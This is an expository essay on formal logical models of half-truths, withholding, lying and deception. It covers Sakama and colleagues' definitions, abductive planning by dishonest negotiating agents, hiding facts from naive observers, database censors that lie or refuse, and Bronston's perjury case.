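When the seller denies the repairs, he therefore also withholds the truth about them, just as a substitution includes an omission. If he invents a guarantee, he withholds the fact that there isn't one. The proof treats everything he says as a single communication, so if he denies the repairs on Monday and admits them on Tuesday, we have to model the two days separately.

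Similarly, a speaker whose half-truth leads the hearer to conclude δ withholds ¬δ. John withholds the fact that his income won't be stable. The definition doesn't mention the bankruptcy, which is his reason for believing ¬δ. To find the facts that a half-truth leaves out of the record, we can ask what the speaker knew that made him reject the hearer's conclusion.

If a speaker lies about one proposition and is sincere about another, which he also wants the hearer to believe, then he lies about the two together. Two statements that are each bullshit can also together be a lie. Suppose a dealer knows that one of two identical cars has a cracked engine block, but not which one, and assures a customer that each is sound. Each assurance is bullshit because he has no belief about whether that particular car is sound. But he believes that the two assurances can't both be true, so if he wants the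 customer to believe both, he is lying about the pair.

Sakama and colleagues say that two half-truths leading to the same conclusion need not form a half-truth when combined, because a hearer who would draw the conclusion from either statement may not draw it from both. This is true of real hearers. If John truthfully told Mary that he got a permanent job in January, she would expect him to have a stable income. She would expect the same if he truthfully said he got one in June. If he mentioned both, she might wonder what had happened to the first job.

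In their logic, however, joining two such half-truths always produces another half-truth. If Mary believes that the January job guarantees a stable income, she must also believe that the January and June jobs together guarantee one, because the inference is monotonic. The other seven conditions hold for the joint statement whenever they hold for both statements separately. To get the result Sakama and colleagues describe, we would have to replace the conditional σ → δ with a default rule that the second job can block.

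The conditional is also a problem because John, who believes σ and ¬δ, must think that Mary is wrong to believe "if σ then δ". In this model, a half-truth therefore works only on someone who the speaker thinks already has a false belief. This leaves out a buyer who reasons by a default rule.

An earlier version, which Heidenreich reproduces, suits her better. In that version, the speaker thinks the hearer will infer δ from σ unless she believes ¬δ. Sakama and colleagues first published this as a definition of deception, and Sakama later relabelled it half-truth.

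### Duties, consequences and effects

Sakama and colleagues' definition of withholding information covers both a job applicant who hides a criminal record from an employer and a homeowner who keeps quiet when a robber demands to know where the valuables are, so that the robber won't find out. They point out that withholding is wrong only if there is an expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide the information, but their logic can't express any of these.

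Other logics have an operator O for what ought to be the case. We could add the condition O Cσ, which means that the speaker ought to communicate σ. The applicant would meet this condition if the law or the employer's rules required disclosure, but the homeowner would not. The logic doesn't determine when such a duty exists, so we would have to take that from the law, a promise or the customs of the trade.

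The logic also treats a speaker as having communicated everything that follows from his words. Under this assumption, a seller who has told the buyer both facts about Rossi's can't be withholding the repairs, even if he mentioned them an hour apart and hoped she wouldn't connect them. A company would count as having told its customers everything implied by sixty pages of small print. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be too strong. For real cases, it would be better to count only what the intended hearer could reasonably be expected to work out.

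Speakers in this logic are always right about their own beliefs and intentions, so they know when they are telling a half-truth. This makes it hard to represent a salesman who has half convinced himself that the repairs don't matter.

None of the four definitions requires the hearer to believe anything. If Mary has already heard about the bankruptcy and John doesn't know this, he still tells her a half-truth. This is useful for judging John, because his conduct is the same whether or not she already knew. To say that he deceived her, we also need to establish that he misled her.

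Sakama and colleagues do this with a causal operator. They write φ ⇒ ψ to mean that ψ is a consequence of φ, which implies that both are true. If HT(σ, δ) stands for the eight conditions, and WI(σ) for withholding σ, then two of their definitions of deception are:

- By half-truth: HT(σ, δ) ⇒ Bₕδ
- By withholding: WI(σ) ⇒ Bₕ¬σ

The seller withholds information about the repairs if he wants the buyer not to believe they happened. He deceives her by withholding it only if she comes to believe there were no repairs, so leaving her with no opinion isn't enough.

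Neither formula requires the hearer's new belief to be false. If the company unexpectedly recovers and John's income is stable after all, by the formula he has still deceived Mary about it. By the same reasoning, Sartre's prisoner Ibbieta would have deceived the guards about where Gris was, although they found Gris where Ibbieta had said he was. If we want deception to mean causing a false belief, we have to add ¬δ to the definition of deception by half-truth, and σ to the definition of deception by withholding.

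### Rival definitions of deception

Heidenreich compared several logical definitions of deception with the conditions that he found most philosophers accept. The deceiver must have a particular victim, must not believe the proposition himself, must intend to deceive, must supply some evidence and must succeed. He doesn't have to make a statement. None of the definitions satisfied all these requirements. Those of O'Neill (2003), Firozabadi and colleagues (1998) and Meggle (2000) fail in different ways:

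| Definition | What is wrong with it | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| O'Neill: the speaker believes δ is false and wants the hearer to believe it, and she does. | The speaker doesn't have to do anything. | A friend has told the buyer that the engine is fine. The seller counts as deceiving her before he has opened his mouth. |
| Firozabadi and colleagues, in one version: the speaker believes δ is false and brings it about that the hearer believes it. | There is no intention. | Steffi counts as deceiving Paul when he misunderstands which Lewis the talk is about. |
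| Meggle: the speaker believes δ is false, wants the hearer to believe it, and communicates something that leads her to do so. | It requires communication. | Someone who wears a wedding ring to seem married doesn't count as deceiving anyone, unless we treat wearing it as communication. |

Heidenreich found one definition of lying that met all his conditions, an earlier one by Sakama and colleagues that is identical to the one in the first table. He marked down O'Neill's definition because the liar in it only wants to seem sincere to the hearer. But the crime boss wants exactly this, so Heidenreich's condition may be too narrow.

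For deception by omission, Sakama and Caminada use two more operators. Eφ means that the speaker brings φ about, and Fφ means that he lets φ continue. The speaker believes that δ is false and doesn't say so (Bₛ¬δ ∧ ¬C¬δ), and this has one of Chisholm and Feehan's four effects:

- E Bₕδ: the hearer comes to believe the falsehood.
- F Bₕδ: she goes on believing it.
- E ¬Bₕ¬δ: she stops believing the truth.
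- F ¬Bₕ¬δ: she goes on without believing it.

Heidenreich reproduces the formulas with an arrow connecting the speaker's silence to the result. The arrow has to mean that the silence caused the result, which again depends on what the hearer would otherwise have believed. If it were an ordinary "if ... then", which is true whenever its first half is false, every speaker who told the truth would satisfy all four formulas.

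Sakama and Caminada give each formula with and without an intention to deceive. The versions without it cover a mechanic who knows about the repairs but chats with the buyer about the weather, not realising that she is thinking of buying the car.

Their definition of withholding in the same paper also differs from the later one. It requires the speaker to want the hearer to believe something false, while the later one only requires the speaker to want the hearer not to believe the truth. If the homeowner who refuses to answer the robber only wants him not to know where the valuables are, she is withholding information by the later definition but not by the earlier one.

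### A deception that never came

The logician Raymond Smullyan tells of being in bed with flu on 1 April 1925, when his older brother Emile came in and said he would deceive him that day as he had never been deceived before. Raymond waited all day, but nothing happened. That night, Emile got him to agree that he had expected a deception and that it hadn't come, and concluded that he had therefore deceived him.

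Icard models the story by ranking the possibilities from most to least plausible for Raymond:

| Time | Most plausible | Next | Least plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the announcement | Emile will play a trick. | Emile won't deceive him. | Emile will deceive him by doing nothing. |
| Late in the day | Emile won't deceive him. | Emile will deceive him by doing nothing. | Emile will play a trick. |
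| After the explanation | Emile has deceived him by doing nothing. | Emile hasn't deceived him. | Emile has played a trick. |

Emile's announcement that he will deceive Raymond is true, but it leads Raymond to two false beliefs. Raymond first expects a trick, because he applies a default rule that someone who promises a deception will play one. When no trick comes, he gives up that belief but wrongly concludes that Emile hasn't deceived him at all.

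Afterwards, Raymond lay in bed and puzzled over what had happened. If Emile hadn't deceived him, then Raymond hadn't got what he expected, so Emile had deceived him. But if Emile had deceived him, then Raymond had got exactly what he expected, so Emile hadn't deceived him.

Icard argues that this isn't a real paradox. The first half of the reasoning is valid but starts from a false assumption, since Emile did deceive Raymond. The second half contains a mistake. If Raymond expected a deception and got one, he wasn't deceived about whether there would be one, but he could still be deceived about something else, and he was wrong about what kind of deception it would be.

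In this model, Raymond is deceived about a proposition if he believes it is false when it is true, or true when it is false. Icard's *The Surprise Deception Paradox* explains that this leaves out the deceiver's intention, which the story lets us take for granted. But suppose Emile had planned an ordinary trick, forgotten about it, and invented his explanation at bedtime. Raymond would have heard the same words and held the same false belief all day that a trick was coming. In the original story, the announcement meets the conditions for a half-truth, provided that Emile already planned to do nothing. In the altered version it doesn't, because in the morning Emile himself believed there would be a trick. Raymond's beliefs are the same in both versions, so we would need other evidence to determine which is true, such as a note Emile wrote that morning recording his plan.

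### Eighty-one ways to mislead

Ismail and Attia, in *Towards a Logical Analysis of Misleading and Trust Erosion*, start from the hearer's side, because they want to model how she loses trust in a source. By their definition, she judges an event to be misleading if:

1. a source conveys a proposition P,
2. P, together with what she takes to be common ground, defeasibly implies Q, and
3. Q is false, or the source doesn't believe it.

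Under this definition, P and Q can be the same, as in an ordinary lie. The source can be a faulty sensor, and the recipient doesn't have to believe it. If a student claims to have spent the night working on a dissertation, a professor who saw the student at a party that night will judge the claim misleading without believing it. Since the inference from P to Q is defeasible, the definition also suits a buyer who reasons by default rules.

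Ismail and Attia then ask four questions about the event. Each has three possible answers, so there are 3⁴ = 81 variants. If we score the answers 0, 1 or 2, the questions are:

- Did the source intend to avoid harming the hearer (0), intend neither to harm her nor to avoid it (1), or intend to harm her (2)?
- Did it intend not to deceive her (0), have no intention either way (1), or intend to deceive her (2)?
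- Did it believe P (0), have no belief about P (1), or believe that P was false (2)?
- Would believing Q have a good (0), neutral (1) or bad (2) effect on her?

They rank the variants by how much they damage trust, and give most weight to harm, then to deception, then to belief in P, and least to the effect. The rank is therefore 27 times the first score, plus 9 times the second, plus 3 times the third, plus the fourth. Suppose that buying the car turns out badly for the buyer:

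| Case | Harm | Deceive | Belief in P | Effect | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dealer mentions the cold start in good faith. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The seller tells the half-truth and doesn't care what happens to her. | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 47 |
| The seller denies the repairs and doesn't care what happens to her. | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 53 |
| The seller tells the half-truth because he wants her to lose money. | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 74 |

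When the motive is the same, the lie ranks only slightly above the half-truth. A malicious half-truth ranks far above an indifferent lie, because no combination of the other answers can outweigh a difference in the intention to harm.

The scheme can also cover silence if the silence conveys something. In one example, Steve and Ashley have applied for the same internship, and only the successful applicant will get an email. Steve gets it, but doesn't say so when Ashley asks, because he wants to spare her feelings. She keeps waiting and misses another good opportunity. This case has rank 26, because Steve intended to deceive Ashley but not to harm her.

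Ismail and Attia base the order on earlier experiments, including a study by Levine and Schweitzer, who concluded that selfishness and a willingness to harm damage trust, but that deception alone doesn't always. Ismail and Attia haven't tested the 81 variants and say this needs laboratory work, so the exact ranks don't mean much. It is also unclear whether a slightly worse motive should always outweigh a much worse effect.

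### Is a half-truth better than a lie?

Sakama and colleagues rank dishonest acts by type. They propose that an agent should:

- never lie if bullshit would achieve its objective,
- never lie or bullshit if withholding would, and
- never lie, bullshit or withhold if a half-truth would.

One proposed ranking treats half-truths as the least bad form of dishonesty, followed by withholding information, bullshit and lies. A liar plants a belief he thinks is false, while a bullshitter plants one without knowing whether it is false. Someone who withholds information says nothing he disbelieves, and someone who tells a half-truth says something he believes. The proposal gives speakers both moral and selfish reasons to follow the ranking, the selfish ones being that milder dishonesty should bring milder punishment if the victim finds out.

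Every half-truth provably includes withholding, so it is odd to rank half-truths above withholding. The seller who mentions the cold start hides the same repairs as a seller who keeps quiet, and also tries to give the buyer a false belief. In the formal version of the rule, the agent chooses between withholding a statement and using that same statement as a half-truth. The seller doesn't face this choice, because he has no reason to hide the cold start. He is hiding the repairs either way, and has to decide whether to mention the cold start as well.

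In *The morality of deception*, the philosopher William Lycan says there is no good argument that a plain lie is morally worse than deceiving someone by implication, other things being equal. He rejects a more familiar scale, reflected in how many people talk, that puts lying as the worst, followed closely by deliberate misleading, then concealing facts and withholding information, with a mere lack of transparency near the other end. He does see a large gap between misleading someone and merely not revealing something.

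| View | How it orders the acts |
|---|---|
| Sakama and colleagues | Half-truths are better than withholding, and withholding is better than lying. |
| The familiar scale | Withholding is better than misleading, and misleading is better than lying. |
| Lycan | Merely not revealing something is different in kind. There is no good argument that lying is worse than misleading. |

Lycan's view fits the definition of a half-truth better than the ranking by Sakama and colleagues does. Both the liar and the person who tells a half-truth intend the hearer to believe something they think is false, but the liar states it, while the person who tells a half-truth leaves the hearer to infer it. Someone who only withholds a truth may be satisfied if the hearer has no opinion.

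The selfish reason for the ranking is also weak, at least in negotiations. Targets who discover paltering judge it about as harshly as lying, so a negotiator who chooses a half-truth in the hope of milder punishment probably won't get it. This doesn't settle the moral question, because the targets could be too harsh.

Sakama and colleagues also suggest that an agent caught telling a half-truth can perhaps still be trusted not to lie, while an agent caught lying can't be trusted at all. This is a weak reason for trusting the car seller. Someone who follows the rules in their model tells a half-truth whenever that is enough to deceive, and may still lie when it isn't. If the buyer catches the seller in a half-truth, she can't tell whether he refuses to lie or hasn't needed to yet.

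## Calculating which omissions or falsehoods change a conclusion

A judge may want to know which of the seller's omissions or falsehoods led the buyer to believe wrongly that the engine had been fine. We can find out by editing the seller's report, R, and running the buyer's reasoning again. Let E be a set of omitted truths we restore and F a set of falsehoods we remove. The edited report is (R − F) ∪ E, and the edit works if the buyer would no longer draw the false conclusion from it.

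Restoring every omitted truth and removing every falsehood usually changes the conclusion, but it doesn't show which of these edits mattered. For that we need the minimal sets of edits. A set is minimal if it changes the conclusion and no smaller part of it would.

Suppose the buyer's reasoning follows this small logic program:

- fine ← cold, not trouble
- trouble ← repairs
- trouble ← rossi, specialist

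The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". "Not trouble" means that the program can't derive *trouble*, so the first line is the buyer's default rule about cold starts. Under the last line, the engine has had trouble if the car spent Monday at Rossi's and Rossi's takes only cars with engine trouble. The record contains the cold start, the repairs, both facts about Rossi's, the new timing belt and the worn tyres. The seller reports only the cold start, so the program derives *fine*.

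| Truths we restore | Does the buyer still conclude that the engine has been fine? |
|---|---|
| The timing belt and the tyres | Yes |
| The repairs | No |
| Only that the car was at Rossi's | Yes |
| Only that Rossi's takes cars with engine trouble | Yes |
| Both facts about Rossi's | No |

Two minimal edits change the conclusion. One restores the omitted repairs, and the other restores both facts about Rossi's. A judge who tested the omissions one at a time would find only the first edit. This would be a serious mistake if the seller was acting for a friend and knew about Rossi's but not about the repairs.

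Some edits have to restore a truth and take out a falsehood together. Suppose the only evidence of engine trouble is a repair bill, and the buyer would ignore the bill if she thought it belonged to another car:

- fine ← cold, not trouble
- trouble ← bill, not mixup

The seller mentions the cold start, omits the bill, and falsely says that the shop keeps sending him another customer's bills. If we only restore the bill, the buyer assumes it is another customer's. If we only remove the falsehood, she still doesn't know about the bill. She stops believing that the engine has been fine only if we do both, so a fact-checker who only deleted the false statement would not correct her belief.

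### Adding and removing hypotheses

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it. Traditional abduction can only add hypotheses. Extended abduction, which Inoue and Sakama introduced in 1995, can also remove them. It can also be used to look for changes that would stop a conclusion from following, which they call anti-explanations. *Computing Extended Abduction Through Transaction Programs* (Inoue and Sakama, 1999) develops a way to compute extended abduction.

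*An abductive framework for computing knowledge base updates* (Sakama and Inoue, 2003) gives an example with two birds, Tweety and Opus. A program contains the rule that birds fly unless something is wrong with them, and the fact that Tweety has a broken wing. If we see Tweety flying, we can explain this by removing the fact that its wing is broken, since the wing has presumably healed. If we later notice that Opus no longer flies, we can add the hypothesis that Opus has a broken wing. This hypothesis is called an anti-explanation because it stops the program from deriving that Opus flies.

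The judge's edits are anti-explanations of the buyer's false conclusion. In extended abduction, the modeller lists the hypotheses that the program may add or remove, so we can restrict additions to omitted truths and removals to falsehoods. Without this restriction, removing the true statement about the cold start would also count as a solution. Allowing such removals would be useful for finding which true statement the seller had used to mislead the buyer.

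A program can also have several answer sets, or possible sets of conclusions, like the extensions of default rules. A skeptical anti-explanation removes the conclusion from every answer set, while a credulous one only has to leave at least one answer set without it. If the buyer only thinks that cars at Rossi's usually have engine trouble, telling her that the car was there is a credulous anti-explanation. It changes a cautious buyer's mind, but may not change the mind of someone who picks one answer set and believes everything in it.

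Sakama and Inoue turn the search for these changes into another logic program, which they call an update program:

1. For each fact that may change, the program can either include it or leave it out.
2. It marks each difference from the original, such as "+bill" for an addition and "−mixup" for a removal.
3. It discards the versions from which the unwanted conclusion still follows.
4. Of the remaining versions, it keeps those with minimal sets of marks.

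The bill and the mix-up are two facts that may change, so there are four versions, and only the one marked "+bill" and "−mixup" remains. Twenty such facts give more than a million versions, though a good solver doesn't have to check them one by one.

### Using the same method to deceive

A speaker can use extended abduction to plan a deception. Sakama (2011), in *Dishonest Reasoning by Abduction*, uses it to characterise lying, bullshitting and withholding information. In a later, simplified version that Heidenreich reproduces, K is what the speaker knows and D contains statements that he believes false or has no opinion about. He wants to support a conclusion that doesn't follow from K, or to avoid one that does. To do this, he leaves out a set J of things he knows and adds a set I of statements from D, and then argues from (K − J) ∪ I. What he is doing depends on I:

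- If I is empty, he is withholding information.
- If I contains statements but he believes none of them false, he is bullshitting.
- If he believes at least one statement in I false, he is lying.

The seller's half-truth counts as withholding here, because he adds nothing.

As with d-kernels, the seller has to block every line of reasoning that leads to the truth, while the judge needs to restore only one of them. The seller also plans using his own rules, so his plan may fail if the buyer reasons differently.

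Sakama distinguishes between making someone deduce a wrong conclusion and stopping them from finding a correct explanation. Suppose the buyer hears a knocking noise during the test drive and wonders what causes it. If the seller hides that this type of engine often has worn bearings, the buyer may not think of the right explanation, even if she doesn't settle on a wrong one.

### The camera shop

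If several plans would work, the speaker needs a way to choose between them. *A Logical Formulation for Negotiation Among Dishonest Agents* (Sakama, Son and Pontelli, 2011) builds a preference for honesty into the program. Its example is a customer who wants a good camera by maker C at a discount.

The seller offers camera A, made by C, and says it is of good quality and that students get a discount. He has no idea how good it is, so his claim about quality is bullshit. The customer isn't a student. The seller then offers camera B, made by D, and says it is also of good quality and is on sale to anyone who pays cash. He knows B's quality isn't good, so this claim about quality is a lie. When the customer won't buy a D camera at that price, the seller offers a lower one to people who join the shop's mailing list. The customer agrees to join, without meaning it, and buys the camera.

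In the program, the seller has beliefs about the cameras, hypotheses about the customer (such as that he is a student), and separate lists of possible lies and bullshit. To claim that B is good, the seller first has to set aside his belief that it isn't, just as a substitution starts with an omission. The program therefore makes beliefs that conflict with a possible lie optional, but gives strong priority to keeping them. It ranks them above hypotheses, followed by bullshit and then lies.

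We can work through one of the paper's smaller programs by giving its symbols a meaning. Suppose a seller has to persuade a customer that a camera is reliable. He knows the rule that a camera is reliable if it passed the factory test and has been stored somewhere dry. He may assume that it has been stored somewhere dry, but knows that it failed the test, so he can't make the case honestly. He has two other options:

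- He can lie that it passed the test, assume that it has been kept dry, and derive that it is reliable.
- He can simply say that it is reliable, which is bullshit because he doesn't know whether it is.

The program chooses the bullshit.

An agent with what Sakama and colleagues call a deliberate strategy gives an honest response whenever it has one. In the camera shop, a seller with this strategy would offer camera A without mentioning its quality. He may lose the sale, because the deal in the dialogue depends on the lie about camera B.

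However, the preference covers only what the seller adds, so the seller can withhold information and still count as honest. An offer counts as honest if it doesn't rely on anything from the lists of lies and bullshit. One of the paper's examples of an honest offer is selling camera B to a student at a low price without mentioning its quality, which the seller knows is poor.

The classification also depends on how the modeller writes the program. Sakama and colleagues classify the customer's promise to join the mailing list as bullshit, because the customer's program contains no belief about joining. But in the story the customer doesn't want to join, so the promise is closer to a lie.

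### Hiding facts from an unsuspecting hearer

The speaker's problem also has a probabilistic version. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Deception through Half-Truths*, study an attacker who can hide facts but not change them. Their model has two stages. The first contains n independent facts, each true with a known probability. The second contains events whose probabilities depend on some of these facts. The interaction has four steps:

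1. Chance determines which of the facts are true.
2. The attacker sees all of them and hides up to k.
3. The observer sees the rest and works out the probabilities of the later events. She uses the original probabilities for the hidden facts, as if they were missing by accident.
4. The later events happen or don't.

The attacker may want to move the hearer's beliefs as far as possible from the correct probabilities, or as close as possible to a particular false belief. The hearer is naive in both cases. Estornell and colleagues argue that naive hearers are common in practice, such as trading programs that relied on public lists of orders and proved vulnerable to fake orders.

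They prove that hiding facts can make the buyer's beliefs about as wrong as their measure allows. Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts, each with a 0.7% chance of being faulty, and breaks down if any part is faulty. Usually about seven parts will be faulty. If exactly seven are, and the seller hides their test results, the buyer sees 993 good results and seven missing ones. She thinks each missing result has only a 0.7% chance of being bad, so she is about 95% sure that the machine will work, although it is certain to break down. With more parts and a suitably lower fault rate, she gets even closer to certainty.

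In this example it is obvious what to hide, but the general problem is extremely hard. Suppose that all n facts are true but the observer thinks each of them is extremely unlikely. If the attacker shows her a fact, she knows that it is true, and if he hides it, she is almost sure that it is false. So he controls which facts she believes by choosing what to hide. Now suppose that a later event happens exactly when some complicated logical formula about the facts is true. To convince her that the event will happen, he has to find a combination of true and false facts that makes the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, one of the standard hard problems in computer science.

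If such a combination exists, the best choice makes her almost certain of the event; otherwise, every choice leaves her almost certain that it won't happen. Even a very rough approximation to the best choice would therefore reveal whether the formula can be satisfied. Estornell and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a choice within any polynomial factor of the best one, unless P = NP. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.) They prove similar results for randomized algorithms and for attackers aiming at a particular false belief.

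The problem becomes easier if the later events depend on the facts in a simple way:

| How a later event depends on the facts | What the attacker can compute quickly |
|---|---|
| In any way at all | Not even a rough approximation, in the worst case |
| Only on how many of the relevant facts are true, with the probability always rising or always falling as the number grows | A choice that achieves at least 1/n of the maximum |
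| On a weighted sum of the facts | The best choice |

A voter's opinion, for example, may depend on a count, such as how many friends like a candidate. Finding the best choice is still hard in this case, even if each event depends on only two facts. A polynomial-time algorithm that could get as close as we like to the best choice would let us get equally close to the best solution of another problem, choosing k people from a network so that as many pairs of them as possible are friends. Estornell and colleagues take that to be impossible unless P = NP.

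With a weighted sum, each omission has its own separate effect. Suppose the chance of a breakdown in the next year is 0.4 if the car has had recent engine trouble, plus 0.2 if the tyres are worn, plus 0.1 if the mileage is high. All three are true, so the chance is 0.7. If the buyer initially gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, hiding them has these effects on her estimate:

- Engine trouble lowers it by 0.4 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.28.
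- Worn tyres lower it by 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10.
- High mileage lowers it by 0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.01.

A seller who can hide two facts picks the first two, and the buyer's estimate falls to 0.32.

A simple method for other cases is to hide facts one at a time, choosing whichever helps most at each step. This can fail badly when hiding any single fact achieves little but hiding several together achieves a lot. Estornell and colleagues therefore run this method alongside the one that guarantees 1/n of the maximum, and keep the better result. In simulations on random networks, the one-at-a-time method was highly effective and accounted for most of the combination's success. On networks designed to defeat it, it eventually did poorly, while the combination did about as well as the guaranteed method.

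These experiments measured how well the algorithms chose what to hide, not whether people would be fooled. The distance measure is also odd. For a single event, it is the chance that two independent draws differ, one using the true probability and the other the observer's. If the true probability is 0.5, the distance is 0.5 whatever the observer believes.

The hardness results offer hearers little protection. They concern the worst case, and a seller with five facts can try all 32 choices of which to hide. Even in hard cases, a deceiver may not need the best set of omissions. A judge can also still check a particular omission, and only has to work out the hearer's conclusion with and without it.

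### Keeping a secret in published data

So far the speaker has wanted the hearer to believe something false. He may instead only want to stop her from learning a secret, even if she can combine several pieces of information. Inoue, Sakama and Wiese (2011) show in *Confidentiality-Preserving Data Publishing for Credulous Users by Extended Abduction* that extended abduction can solve this problem too.

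Suppose a hospital wants to publish a database without revealing who has AIDS. It contains two facts and a rule:

- Mary has AIDS.
- Pete takes medicine 1.
- Anyone whose record lists medicine 1 but not medicine 2 has AIDS or flu.

There are two answer sets. Mary has AIDS in both, while Pete has AIDS in one and flu in the other. A credulous reader accepts anything that is true in at least one answer set, so the hospital has to remove AIDS from both. It must delete Mary's diagnosis, and for Pete it has three minimal options:

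- Delete the fact that he takes medicine 1.
- Delete the rule.
- Add the false statement that he takes medicine 2.

Like the judge, the hospital is looking for an anti-explanation, but it is allowed to remove truths and add falsehoods rather than restore truths and remove falsehoods. Inoue and colleagues acknowledge that their method may leave readers with incorrect beliefs, and describe it as using dishonesty for security.

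### Refusing, lying or both

Controlled query evaluation is a way to protect a database's secrets from users who combine its answers. *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation* (Biskup and Weibert, 2007) describes this method, which goes back to Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet (1983) and Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian (1995). The administrator lists the secrets, and a program called a censor checks each answer before the user sees it, using a log of earlier answers and what the user knew beforehand. If an answer would reveal a secret, the censor either refuses to answer or lies.

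*Lying versus refusal for known potential secrets* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2001) compares lying with refusal. *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2002) covers both methods and their combination in a single framework.

Suppose an employer can put yes-or-no questions to a clinic's database about Ruth, a job applicant. The censor must not reveal that she has diabetes, asthma, epilepsy or migraine, if she does. If she doesn't have one of them, it may say so. The employer knows that the clinic prescribes a certain drug only for epilepsy or migraine. Here are the rules for three kinds of censor:

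- **Refusal only:** Refuse if either "yes" or "no" would reveal a secret, whichever is true.
- **Lying only:** Lie if the true answer would reveal that Ruth has at least one of the four conditions, even if it doesn't reveal which.
- **Both:** Tell the truth if it reveals no individual secret. If it does, lie, unless the lie would also imply a secret, in which case refuse.

Ruth has asthma and epilepsy, and takes the drug. The employer asks five questions:

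| Question | True answer | Refusal only | Lying only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does she have diabetes? | No | Refuses | No | No |
| Does she have asthma? | Yes | Refuses | No (lie) | No (lie) |
| Does she take the drug? | Yes | Yes | No (lie) | Yes |
| Does she have epilepsy? | Yes | Refuses | No (lie) | Refuses |
| Does she have migraine? | No | Refuses | No | Refuses |

In the first column of answers, the database refuses to say whether Ruth has diabetes, although it could safely say that she doesn't. If the censor refused only when the truth would reveal a secret, it would answer "no" about diabetes and refuse to answer about asthma. An employer who knew the rule would then conclude that she has asthma, much as buyers in a disclosure game work out what a seller's silence means. Biskup and Weibert assume that users know both the list of secrets and how the censor works, so a refusal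 must not depend on the true answer, even though this means the censor sometimes withholds harmless answers.

A censor that can lie but can't refuse to answer must never let the employer learn that at least one of the secrets is true. In logical terms, it has to protect the disjunction of all its secrets. If it truthfully said that Ruth takes the drug, the employer would know that she has epilepsy or migraine, both of which are secrets. If the employer then asked about epilepsy, "yes" would reveal one secret and "no" would imply the other. The censor therefore lies about the drug, although taking the drug isn't a secret.

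A censor that can both lie and refuse doesn't have to protect the disjunction, because it can refuse when neither the true answer nor a lie is safe. In the example, it gives two true answers, one lie and two refusals. The refusal-only censor gives one true answer and four refusals, and the lying-only censor gives two true answers and three lies. The combined censor can also safely start a session with an employer who already knows that Ruth takes the drug. The lying-only censor can't, because that employer already knows the disjunction.

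The order of the questions can affect the result. If the employer had asked about epilepsy and migraine before asking about the drug, the combined censor would have said "no" to both. It would then have had to lie about the drug too, because the truth would have contradicted its earlier answers. Its answers would have been the same as the lying-only censor's.

All three censors satisfy a strict definition of confidentiality. For each secret, there is another possible database in which the secret isn't true but the censor would give the same answers. When the employer asks about asthma, for example, the combined censor says "no" whether or not Ruth has it. An employer who knows how the censor works therefore learns nothing from this answer and shouldn't be deceived by it. A naive employer, however, comes to believe that she doesn't have asthma, even if she does. The definition doesn't rule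 out such false beliefs.

If a database is incomplete, the censor can also say "don't know", truthfully or not. In an example from Biskup and Weibert, Jim is supposed to be doing housework but secretly goes to watch his favourite team. He has to hide from his wife both the result and the fact that he knows it, since knowing it would reveal that he went to the match. The secret is therefore that the database contains an answer at all, and "don't know" is the only reply that protects it.

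Censors that hide too much are safe but useless, so *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (2015) studies optimal censors, which answer as much as possible while still keeping the secrets. There may be several. If we want to hide the repairs to the car, one optimal censor might reveal that it was at Rossi's but hide what kind of cars Rossi's takes, while another does the reverse. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) avoids choosing between them by giving only the answers that every optimal censor would give, so it would hide both facts. The paper proves that this preserves confidentiality for yes-or-no questions that join conditions with "and", meaning that users can't tell the database from one without secrets. The guarantee doesn't extend to questions that join such conditions with "or".

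## What the formal models leave out

Most of the models so far represent a report as a set of propositions. A set does not include the question a remark answers, what the speaker takes for granted, the order in which he says things or what he owes the hearer. Any of these can affect whether the hearer ends up with a false belief. We can fill most of these gaps, but only by adding information that comparing T with R doesn't provide.

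### A true answer to a different question

In 1966, a creditor's lawyer questioned the film producer Samuel Bronston under oath about his bankrupt company's assets. The lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and Bronston said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any, and Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but Bronston had also once had a personal Swiss account. According to *The Whole Truth?* (López 2023), everyone in the courtroom took his answer to mean no. A jury convicted him of perjury, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973).

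Let p be the proposition that Bronston once had a personal Swiss account, and q the proposition that his company had one. Then T = {p, q} and R = {q}, so he omitted p. If the lawyer had instead asked whether the company had ever had a Swiss account, Bronston could have given the same answer, with the same T and R, and nobody would have concluded anything about his personal accounts.

Limiting the record to what the lawyer asked doesn't solve this. It correctly gives an omission in the real hearing and none in the imaginary one. But it would give the same omission if Bronston had refused to answer, even though a refusal wouldn't have convinced anyone that he had never had an account.

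The philosopher Paul Grice explained how hearers get from what a speaker says to what he suggests. They assume that he is cooperating, which means following four maxims:

- **Quality:** Don't say anything false.
- **Quantity:** Say as much as the conversation requires, and no more.
- **Relation:** Be relevant.
- **Manner:** Be clear.

An implicature is a conclusion that a hearer draws from a remark by assuming that the speaker follows these maxims. In one of López's examples, Chris asks how the exam went, and Sam says that some students got an A. If all of them had, Quantity would have required Sam to say so. Chris therefore concludes that not all of them did, although the remark would still be true if they had.

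Bronston's answer relied on the maxim of Relation. The Supreme Court noted that competent witnesses don't usually give irrelevant answers, so a questioner may look for a connection between the question and the reply. The company's account is relevant to a question about personal accounts only if Bronston means that the company's account was the only one.

To model this, we can make the hearer's inference depend on the question under discussion, an idea that the linguist Craige Roberts and the philosopher Andreas Stokke have studied in detail. List the basic answers to the question. If the hearer takes the report to be a complete reply, she applies the closed-world assumption to those answers alone:

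| What the hearer thinks Bronston is answering | Basic answers | His reply | What she adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which Swiss accounts have there been, his or the company's? | p, q | q | ¬p |
| Did the company have a Swiss account? | q | q | Nothing |
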